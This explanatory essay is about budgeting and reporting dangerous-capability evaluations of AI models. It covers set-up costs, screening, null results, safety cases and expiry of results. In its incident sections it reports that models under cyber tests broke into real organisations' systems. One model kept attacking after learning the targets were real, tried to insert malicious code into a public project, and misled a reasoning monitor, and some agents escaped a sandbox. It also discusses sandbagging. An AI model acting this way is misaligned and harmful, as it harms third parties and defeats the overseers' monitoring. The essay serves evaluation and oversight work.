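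Five days is little time for long hacking tests. Anthropic's models worked for 10 to 34 hours in each of seven test runs that the company later investigated. A tester doing one such run at a time could fit 3 to 12 into five days. Running many at once would help, but Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that outside testers often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limits. Tests with people take longer still. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, gave participants eight weeks.

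Some deep tests are cheap to run, such as AISI's hacking tasks at about $10 per attempt, but building a harder test can be expensive. A client asked EquiStamp for a version of a hacking benchmark that would use serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a set of ten might cost up to $1 million. One AI company suggested having its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would cost less but put other people's systems at risk.

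Outside testers can't easily insist on more time, because companies give them access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side". So they have to choose between testing a few risks thoroughly and many risks briefly.

### Eight weeks and four risks

Suppose a tester has eight weeks and four equally serious areas of risk to consider, such as hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and AI research. Suppose also that a test lasting *w* weeks has a sensitivity of 1 − e^(−*w*/4). The first week then detects 22% of dangerous capabilities, and each further week detects 22% of those missed earlier.

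If all four dangers are present, a tester who spends two weeks on each area can expect to find 1.57 of them. Spending all eight weeks on one area would find only 0.86 on average, because the later weeks add little. This suggests splitting the time across all four areas.

But testers need time to prepare. They may have to build a scaffold, find experts, write tasks and check that the scoring works. If that takes 1.5 weeks per area, the results change:

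| Areas tested | Weeks of testing in each, after set-up | Sensitivity in each | Dangers found, out of four | Dangers found if set-up took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.5 | 12% | 0.47 | 1.57 |
| Three | 1.2 | 25% | 0.76 | 1.46 |
| Two | 2.5 | 46% | 0.93 | 1.26 |
| One | 6.5 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.86 |

With four areas, set-up takes six of the eight weeks. The tester finds nothing during the 1.5 weeks of set-up in each area, and has to test there long enough afterwards to make the set-up worthwhile. In this example, the best return comes from about three weeks of testing after set-up, or 4.5 weeks per area, so eight weeks is nearly enough for two areas. If there were no set-up, the tester should keep adding areas, because the first week in a new area is always the most productive. Two areas become the best choice once set-up time rises to a little under a week.

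A shorter window makes it even harder to test several areas. In five weeks, a tester would find an average of 0.58 dangers by testing one area and 0.44 by testing two. In five days, the tester would run out of time before finishing the set-up for a single area. Testers who expect short windows therefore need to prepare on an older model. Even then, spreading five days over all four areas would find an average of only 0.24 of the four dangers.

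Broad testing becomes attractive again if the areas can share preparation. If one scaffold served all four areas and took 1.5 weeks to build, testing all four would find 1.34 dangers on average. A scaffold for hacking might well work for AI research too, but it wouldn't help much with a laboratory study of novices.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wants outsiders to test models during training, because a misaligned model could already cause harm at that stage. This would also give testers more time to prepare, though they would test an earlier checkpoint than the one the company releases.

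The advice changes again if one area is more serious than the others. With 1.5 weeks of set-up, a tester should spend all eight weeks on the most serious area if a danger there matters more than about 1.4 times as much as one elsewhere. If it matters twice as much, testing that area alone is worth 1.61, while the best split between that area and one other is worth 1.49. If no set-up is needed, the tester should still test all four areas, spending about four weeks on the serious one and 1.3 weeks on each of the others.

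These weights should reflect how likely the danger is, how much harm it could do, and whether anyone would act on an alarm. Few testers could estimate these factors precisely enough to tell 1.4 from 1.0, so the choice between one area and two will often be a matter of judgement.

Nobody has measured how sensitivity grows with testing time, and the formula probably overstates what long tests find, because it assumes that a tester who keeps going will eventually find almost everything. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that testers can infer much from results outside the specific settings they used. Even eight weeks of testing in one setting might not raise sensitivity above 50%. If sensitivity had that ceiling in every area, all the figures in the table would halve, and testing two areas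 would still be best.

### Four weak results or two untested areas

The four short tests in the example could also mislead readers. Even if all four dangers are present, there is a 61% chance that all four tests find nothing. The developer could then publish four null results, and a reader who didn't know how brief the tests were might think that someone had checked everything. A null result from a test with 12% sensitivity should lower a 10% chance of danger only to 8.9%.

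With two longer tests, two areas have no result at all. Whether that is better depends partly on what the developer does about the gap. Suppose each danger has a 10% chance of being present and causes a loss of 100 if nobody guards against it. Safeguards for one area cost 1 and cut that loss by 80%. The developer adds safeguards when a test finds a danger and leaves them off after a null result. The expected losses over all four areas are:

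| Testing plan | Untested areas get safeguards | Untested areas get none |
|---|---|---|
| No set-up cost: four areas, two weeks each | 27.6 | 27.6 |
| No set-up cost: two areas, four weeks each | 16.0 | 30.0 |
| 1.5 weeks of set-up: four areas, half a week each | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 1.5 weeks of set-up: two areas, 2.5 weeks each | 18.7 | 32.7 |

Without set-up costs, testing two areas is much better if the developer protects the other two and slightly worse if it doesn't. With set-up costs, testing two areas is better in both cases, but most of the benefit again comes from the safeguards on the untested areas.

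Putting safeguards on all four areas and testing none of them gives the lowest loss, 12. As in the earlier worked example, dropping safeguards this cheap makes sense only if the test detects at least about 89% of dangers, and none of these tests does. Testing would be more useful if the safeguards cost more or worked less well.

Developers don't always treat an untested area as dangerous. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 without publishing any dangerous capability evaluations. A tester who plans to leave areas out should first find out what the developer will do about them. If the developer will do nothing, brief tests of every area may be a better use of the time, provided they are quick to set up.

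### Tests for mild dangers and severe ones

Testers must also divide their budget between levels of danger within one area. In hacking, for example, they could test whether a model can exploit a known flaw or whether it can break into a well-defended company. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this choice by placing dangers on a single scale of severity.

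A system's true level of danger is *y*ₜ, which tends to rise as AI improves. Testers don't know it, so they estimate it by the highest level at which any test has succeeded. A test-sensitivity function, *r*(*y*), describes how well the tests cover each level. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level *y* is

*F*(*y*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y* to *y*ₜ.

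The estimate is that low only if every test between *y* and the true level misses. If the sensitivity is a constant *k*, the chance that the estimate falls short of the true level by more than *d* is e^(−*kd*), an exponential decay like the one in the eight-week example. The average shortfall, which Bova and colleagues call bias, settles at about 1/*k*, so doubling the sensitivity halves it.

The same formula gives the chance of noticing that a system has crossed a danger threshold. That chance is zero at the crossing and grows as the system moves further past the threshold, because more of the tests above the threshold can succeed. This creates a detection lag, which is the amount of AI progress between the crossing and its discovery.

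Bova and colleagues simulated danger rising by one level per step on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5. They compared two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. The average lag was 0.5 steps for the more sensitive set and 1.5 steps for the weaker one. Even the weaker set missed the threshold crossing less than 10% of the time, because it covered every level.

They then cut the sensitivity of both sets to almost nothing above level 6, as if the testers couldn't afford harder tests. The stronger set now missed the crossing about 10% of the time and the weaker one about 40%. When they also moved the threshold into the poorly tested range, both sets missed the crossing more than 80% of the time, so good tests for mild dangers didn't make up for the missing tests for severe ones.

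If testers looked only for severe dangers, they would see almost nothing until a system was already near the threshold, and governments and companies might have no time to prepare. Governments and companies might even cut funding for the tests because no danger had appeared. Testing only near the current frontier fails more gradually, because testers choose each new test using their last estimate, which was probably too low, so their errors build up. Bova and colleagues therefore advise testers on a fixed budget to balance tests near the current estimate with tests for more severe dangers.

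They also simulated competition, which leads companies to spend less and less on new tests. The early tests kept the estimates fairly accurate at first, but as systems outgrew them, the error rose suddenly just past the threshold. A good record with last year's models may therefore give people too much confidence in this year's results.

The advice is qualitative because Bova and colleagues could not work out the sensitivity function from evaluations by Apollo Research and METR. Their model has only one scale of danger and no false alarms. It assumes that similar spending gives similar sensitivity at every level and that testers can easily move resources from old tests to new ones. Set-up costs would weaken the case for covering many levels or many areas.

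Testers can avoid some of that cost by building one test that covers several levels of difficulty. AISI does this in its cyber ranges by counting the steps a model completes, so testers can see progress towards a severe ability before any model finishes.

### When a deeper test does harm

A deeper test can also endanger people who aren't part of it. To find out how well a model can hack, testers switch off its filters, give it tools and let it work for hours. The attack on Hugging Face happened during such a test, and several other organisations then disclosed their own incidents.

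Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The models were working on exercises from Irregular, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet although their instructions said they weren't. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

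Three other companies had similar incidents with Irregular's tests:

- OpenAI (2026) reported that a model broke into a real website whose name matched that of the fictional target.
- Meta's model Muse Spark broke into another company's systems. Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular.
- Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies in May 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google said that Gemini stopped itself each time and that the company had no need to announce the incidents, ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports.

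AISI gave the models internet access so that they would have the same opportunities as a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions, some aimed at real people, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of harm.

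Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8% of AISI's runs, while Anthropic found intrusions in about one run in 23,500. The two figures measure different things, and AISI's comes from a single exercise in which some agents reused what earlier agents had left behind. But the difference suggests that the risk depends heavily on how testers set up their exercises.

Better set-up would therefore remove much of the hazard, though perhaps not all of it. Anthropic first described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour. It later withdrew that description (Anthropic, 2026), partly because Mythos 5 kept attacking in reruns when researchers made it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but OpenAI's agents had escaped from a sandbox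 that was meant to be isolated.

Isolation also makes a test less realistic, since real attackers can use the internet. AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. This is sensible after these incidents, but AISI's tests may miss abilities that depend on looking things up or downloading unfamiliar tools.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It soon resumed the internal ones, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the external ones had resumed by 31 August under new conditions. Before each evaluation, outside testers should check that the sandbox is sealed, have the model try to escape from it under close supervision, and confirm that the task is solvable. They should also monitor every run as it happens.

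These precautions are worth having, but they add to the set-up time. If they raised it from 1.5 weeks to two per area in the eight-week example, a tester who tried to cover all four areas would have no time left for testing. A tester would find almost as many dangers by covering one area (0.78) as by covering two (0.79).

The risk of an accident during testing also limits how long a test should last. In the earlier example, catching a dangerous model that the developer would otherwise have released avoids a net loss of 95. If the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the first week of testing is worth about 2.1 and the eighth about 0.4. If each week also carries a 1% chance of an accident that causes a loss of 50, the expected loss is 0.5 per week, and the tester should stop after about six weeks. If the chance of an accident were 0.1% per week, the tester could reasonably continue for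 about 15 weeks.

Those sums include everyone's losses. A tester or developer that considers only its own losses will run tests that are too risky, and it may also skimp on containment to save time for the test.

### Screening first, then testing in depth

Testers can run a quick test in each area, then spend the remaining time where the results look worrying. Suppose each quick test takes half a week, including set-up, so testing all four areas leaves six weeks. After 1.5 weeks of further set-up, testers have 4.5 weeks for a deep test of one area, which gives a sensitivity of 68%.

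Screening first helps most when few of the areas are dangerous. Suppose exactly one of the four is. A tester who picks two areas at random and tests both has a 23% chance of finding the danger. Screening first raises that chance to 54% if the screen identifies the right area 80% of the time. The screen is worth using if it is right more than about 34% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

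However, a deep test can't find a danger in an area that the tester has already ruled out after the screen. If the screen detects only 20% of dangers, the two stages together can't detect more than 20%, no matter how good the deep test is.

A cheap screen is most likely to miss abilities that appear only with expensive elicitation. Every model needed at least 30 million tokens to complete "The Last Ones", so a pass-or-fail screen with a limit of 2 million would clear them all. A screen can also miss a danger if the model refuses the task or if the screen relies on general benchmarks. Recording partial progress makes a screen safer, as does testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Testers can also compare scores at two token budgets and test more deeply if the larger budget gives a higher score.

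Anthropic's search for incidents shows how a first stage can fail, although it was a review of old tests rather than a test of ability. The company used an AI agent to find transcripts in which a model might have had internet access. The agent missed a set of them, and Anthropic noticed this only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic could not have found by reading the transcripts the agent had found more closely.

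Anthropic then searched much more widely. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding those four again is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the search works. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

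A screen that relies on the model's own account of what it is doing can also be misled by that account. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, on the three incidents it had studied in depth. They would have caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Monitors that could block actions as they happened caught this behaviour reliably.

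The best way to check a screen is to test some of the areas it cleared. In the eight-week example, adding an unflagged area to the second stage would leave only 1.5 weeks of testing for each area and cut sensitivity from 68% to 31%, which is too large a drop to accept for one model. A company that releases several models a year could instead test one unflagged area deeply with each release, and after a few years it would have some idea of how often its screen misses a danger.

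## How should a null result be reported and used?

However testers spend their budget, most people who act on a null result learn about the test only from what the testers write. Suppose testers run an invented model, Model K, on a simulated company network 60 times, and it never takes over the network. A company might announce the result like this:

> Model K cannot carry out cyberattacks on company networks.

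The tests don't support that claim. A statement they do support would be longer:

> In September 2026, testers ran Model K on one simulated network with no active defenders. They used a version of the 2 September checkpoint that rarely refuses requests. The model failed all 60 independent attempts, so the upper limit on its success rate in this setup is 4.9% (95% confidence). Its best attempt completed 14 of 30 steps. Two engineers spent three weeks improving the scaffold and fine-tuned the model on 200 demonstrations. Each attempt could use 100 million tokens, costing about $50, and a criminal gang could afford far more. The testers did not try several agents working together, an expert guiding the model, or reinforcement learning, so the result is inconclusive for attackers who could use these methods. The result expires on 31 December 2026, or sooner if the developer trains the model further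 or a new scaffold makes it much better at programming. Until then, the developer will keep its filters on hacking requests.

A reader of the longer version can tell which attackers the test covered and when to stop relying on it.

### What published studies leave out

Academic studies rarely give this much detail. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 for their audit *Frontier Lag*, which they posted in May and later revised. They found 18,574 papers that evaluated a named language model on an applied task in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They obtained the full text of 4,766 of these and used a language model to extract what each paper disclosed.

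| Setting | Share of full texts that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Reasoning mode, if the model had one | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Tool use, if the model could use tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% (36 of 3,052) |

About half of the abstracts (52.5%) nevertheless drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the model tested.

The missing dates also made the audit less certain. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated how far each tested model was behind the best one available at the time. When a paper gave no date, they generally assumed the evaluation took place 180 days before publication. On that basis, the median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, it was 3.52 points. Papers that give dates may differ in other ways, but the estimated gap depends a lot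 on evaluation dates, which most papers left out.

These were academic studies, so the percentages don't show how well developers document their tests for dangerous abilities. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for authors. They also cite an audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals. Of these papers, 96.9% gave the model's version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 6.3% mentioned web access. A checklist may therefore lead authors to report the easy details but still omit settings that affect the result.

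### Working out why the model failed

Even a complete list of settings doesn't show whether the testers tried hard enough. In its elicitation guidelines from March 2024, METR advises them to find out why the model failed each task and to treat the failures differently:

- A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. The scaffold may have cut off the instructions, for example, or the model may have refused. Testers should fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the attempt as a success.
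- A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Testers should try to correct such failures on practice tasks, but leave any that remain in the final test.
- A tradeoff has a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A model that checks every step makes fewer mistakes but may run out of tokens. Testers can treat these failures as spurious, or make a reasonable effort on practice tasks and accept what remains.

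Outsiders can check these judgements by reading the transcripts. METR also wants testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team would later test that declaration by trying to prove it wrong.

METR described its advice as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation that followed it. In an overview of its testing resources, METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do the elicitation it recommended within a month. Some outside testers now get five days. METR also warned in the overview that a team could still underestimate a model by misclassifying the model's failures.

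Later practice includes parts of this approach, such as the elicitation standard in the EU's Code of Practice and METR's separate estimates for different ways of scoring GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. OpenAI limited its claim about Sol's failures to "standard configurations". That wording is better than "cannot", but a reader still has to find out what the configurations were and whether an attacker would use them.

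Comparing budgets is a fairly simple way to do the second part. In its example evaluation protocol, METR (2024) recommends a computing budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a human to do the task. If an expert earns $100 an hour, a 12-hour hacking task would justify at least $2,400 per attempt. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, although that average includes much shorter tasks. A serious attacker could spend far more, which is hard to see from the token limit alone. Testers should report budgets in both tokens and money, because the same sum will probably buy more computing next year.

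### What an inability argument assumes

A developer that justifies releasing a model on the grounds that it is too weak to be dangerous needs more than a null result. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the safety case, a method that several British industries use. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. It can include an inability argument, which is an argument that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if the developer removed every restriction.

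The developer has to show that:

- its red team has identified the ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, about as well as real attackers could;
- a model that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out any of those plans;
- the model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning;
- fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant abilities;
- the model will stay incapable as it learns or people modify it.

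A null result directly supports only the claim that the model failed the proxy tasks. The developer needs other evidence for everything else.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024; led by Apollo Research) explains why that evidence is hard to get. The paper is about models that covertly pursue their own goals, but it applies the same assumptions to inability arguments in general. These arguments assume that developers have thought of every relevant ability, tested for each one with realistic tasks, and brought out something close to the model's best performance. There is no agreed way to show that a list of dangerous abilities is complete.

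Like Redwood Research, Balesni and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can hide an ability if the training examples teach a method poorly suited to the model. They suggest comparing each model with smaller ones from the same series. If a larger model falls suddenly below the trend, it may be sandbagging. This comparison works only if ability grows predictably and the models differ in little except size or compute.

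*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators make developers publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. Development would stop if the tests showed unacceptable danger or if the justification was inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify the assumption that its testers can elicit whatever human attackers could, for instance if testers could fine-tune a version without refusals while the public had access only under monitoring. They see no way at present to justify a similar assumption for models that might cause harm on their own. A strict regulator could therefore halt a model even if no test had found anything wrong with it.

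The bank and mortgage tests give mixed evidence on whether publishing assumptions helps. Publishing them didn't get OFHEO's outdated stress test corrected, but the published figures on Dexia's bonds let outsiders see a weakness that the official result concealed. Publication seems most useful when others can redo the calculation and a regulator has to respond to what they find. Clymer and colleagues suggest encouraging such challenges by having regulators review a "risk case", which argues that the model is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case.

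### How large a margin

Attackers may improve on the testers' methods, so a developer needs a margin between what the model did in testing and what would be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues recommend measuring this margin with easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model can do only a simple exercise, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that exercise and a real attack. Sol had very little margin on AISI's "Doing Life" range, which it nearly completed in three attempts.

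METR's 2024 study of GPT-4 was an early attempt to estimate how large a margin should be. METR tested several versions of the model on 195 tasks that were not specifically dangerous, such as fixing servers and answering research questions. The base model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, succeeded 5% of the time. After OpenAI's further training, the model succeeded 30% of the time. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

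METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has fine-tuned it competently. But METR could use only OpenAI's limited fine-tuning service, had not tried many obvious techniques, and expected substantial room for improvement. A margin based on one set of tasks can also be far too small for another. On SWE-bench Lite, adding METR's eight points to GPT-4's early score of 2.7% would have predicted 10.7%, but a later scaffold reached 28.3%. The early SWE-bench scaffold may have been much worse than the one METR started with, in which case the right margin depends heavily on how good the original test was.

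Percentage points are also a poor unit when a model scores zero, because a model that is far from succeeding gets the same score as one that nearly succeeds. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* instead uses compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement as the enhancement. Time horizons are another option, but they need generous margins too. AISI's estimate for the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14 when it raised its token limit. A developer that considered anything below 8 hours safe would have seen a fourfold margin in the old estimate, even though the models were already above that threshold.

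METR's 2024 protocol included a very cautious limit. If a model's horizon was below one hour, METR thought it unlikely that releasing it, or even training a successor with four times the effective compute, would create more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. On METR's later and somewhat different measure, Sol's horizon was about 11 hours, so the old limit doesn't help with today's best models. Clymer and colleagues had predicted that developers would increasingly have to argue that their safeguards work instead of arguing that their models are weak.

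### When a result should expire

A margin shrinks as people find better ways to use the model, so testers can use it to estimate when a null result will expire. If better elicitation doubles a model's horizon every *d* months, a margin of *M* lasts *d* × log₂*M* months. With a doubling every three months, for example, a fourfold margin would last six months. Nobody knows *d* reliably, and one new scaffold might use up the whole margin. Testers should therefore name events that would make the result expire early, such as further training.

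Clymer and colleagues propose approving a model for a fixed period and then reassessing it, as regulators in other industries do when they renew certificates. The best evidence that this would help comes from OFHEO's stress test, which would have given a warning three quarters earlier if it had been refitted regularly. But a short approval period can leave too little time for good elicitation, as Anthropic found when it tested every three months.

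An expiry date also needs a consequence, such as restoring safeguards until a new test is finished. Nobody can restore safeguards on every copy of a model whose weights are public, so before publishing weights, a developer needs a margin that covers whatever people may do with their copies for as long as the model could cause harm.

### What to do with an inconclusive result

Under METR's protocol, testers cannot conclude that a model is below a threshold if the confidence interval includes that threshold. They must either run more tests, with a correction for stopping early, or treat the model as above the threshold. For example, if the threshold for "Doing Life" were a 5% success rate, Sol's ten failures would be inconclusive because they are consistent with a rate of up to 26%.

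However, running more attempts can't resolve doubts about the elicitation. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, a little work on the scaffold improved the results substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR said it could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities in the time it had, which was more useful than reporting a low score as though it were the limit.

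Labeling a result "inconclusive" changes little if the developer can still release the model as it would have after a clean result. Anthropic set a better example by applying precautionary protections to Claude Opus 4. METR suggests that developers should often respond to a worrying result by pausing to build better tests, which may be less burdensome than protecting against a danger that doesn't exist. It also warns that developers may design the new tests to get the answer they want, and recommends that independent experts examine those tests.

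When a model fails an easy test, people are reassured, but when a later model passes it, sceptics can reasonably say that the test was too easy to prove danger. In biology, testers can move from factual questions to troubleshooting experiments and then to coaching novices, without any result being strong enough to justify expensive safeguards. This would be less likely if people first agreed what evidence would justify the safeguards, and then built a test that could provide it.

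Such a test might give novices money, a basic laboratory and several months to make a harmless virus. Half would have AI and half only the internet. The trial by Hong and colleagues was fairly close to this design, but it supplied the materials and was too small. The comparison between groups is important because if most people succeeded without AI, the danger would be real, but safeguards on the model would do little to reduce it.

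A model could fail a very hard test and still be quite dangerous, so failing a harder test is weaker evidence of safety, even though passing it is more convincing evidence of danger. Developers therefore also need easier tests, to measure how far a model is from being dangerous.

### Would every model look dangerous?

Testers can list untried scaffolds and larger budgets for any model, however weak. Readers might therefore conclude that no model is ever safe, and regulators might delay useful products because of dangers that nobody has found. This is a strong objection to a rule that halts development whenever an assumption is in doubt, since Barnett and Thiergart themselves say that developers can't currently justify many of the assumptions.

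The case against using null results is much weaker when the report also says how the model did on easier tasks and how far it got on the hard ones. Clymer and colleagues consider GPT-2 unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and a careful report could say the same, because GPT-2 fails even much easier tasks. If one model completes two steps of a 30-step attack and another completes 28, the headline for both would be "no successful attacks", but a careful report would show the difference. A regulator could then let the developer release the weaker model freely and require safeguards for the stronger one, without claiming to have proved anything about either.

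Readers will probably start to ignore the warnings if every report contains the same ones. Testers can avoid this by listing only the methods that a relevant attacker could plausibly use, and estimating how much time and money each would take to try. For Model K, a reader might learn that a test with several agents would take another week and $5,000, and could reasonably ask why the developer hadn't run it.
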